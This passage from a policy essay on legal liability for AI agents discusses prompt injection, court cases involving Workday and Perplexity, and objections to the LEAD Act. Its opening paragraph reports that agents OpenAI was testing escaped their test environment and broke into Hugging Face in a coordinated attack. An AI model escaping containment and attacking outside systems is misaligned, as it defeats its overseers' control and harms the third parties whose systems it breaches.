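The lawsuit that Kovacs describes concerns attacks by OpenAI's own agents on other computer systems. It is not a claim over prompt injection, because nobody had hijacked the agents with hidden text. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,200 agents coordinated the attack and about 700 carried it out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

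In a case like that, the vendor is running the agents, so it can't argue that a customer failed to supervise them. The owner of the attacked system may also never have accepted the vendor's terms. A ruling could help establish what care vendors owe to strangers, which would matter to the accountancy firm's clients. It would help much less for the customer with the laptop, who has a contract with the vendor and was attacked by an outsider.

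A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of HR software, on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. According to PYMNTS, this could make the vendor directly liable. In March 2026 another court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to people's Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorized it, although the account holders had. That case has gone to a federal appeals court. If Amazon wins, shops could keep out agents they consider unsafe, which might prevent some purchases caused by prompt injection but would also let large platforms exclude competitors.

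### Objections to the bills

Opponents say new liability would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China.

This argument is stronger against rules that delay the release of a model than against a duty to refund hijacked purchases, which vendors could cover by raising subscription prices. The cost of leaks is harder to estimate, so a vendor facing class actions over thousands of mailboxes might reasonably keep its agent out of email until it knew the likely cost. Some customers would lose a useful product, though others would avoid a risk they hadn't understood.

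Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, objects that the LEAD Act's findings treat AI companies as having caused harm before any court has held them liable. The objection is fair for the chatbot cases the findings refer to, but it applies less well to prompt injection, because vendors acknowledge that weakness and no verdict is needed to establish it. However, there are few recorded losses from prompt injection, so Congress would be legislating mostly on the basis of test results.

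A stronger objection is that the LEAD Act covers too much. Its definition of an AI system includes software that makes predictions or recommendations with "algorithmic or computational methods", which could include a spreadsheet or a satnav. The Act also has no exemption like the EU's for free software developed outside a business. A volunteer who published a small agent could therefore face the same strict liability as OpenAI, without the money to defend a lawsuit. Congress could fix this with a narrower definition and an exemption for non-commercial developers, without taking anything away from the customer with the $900 laptop.
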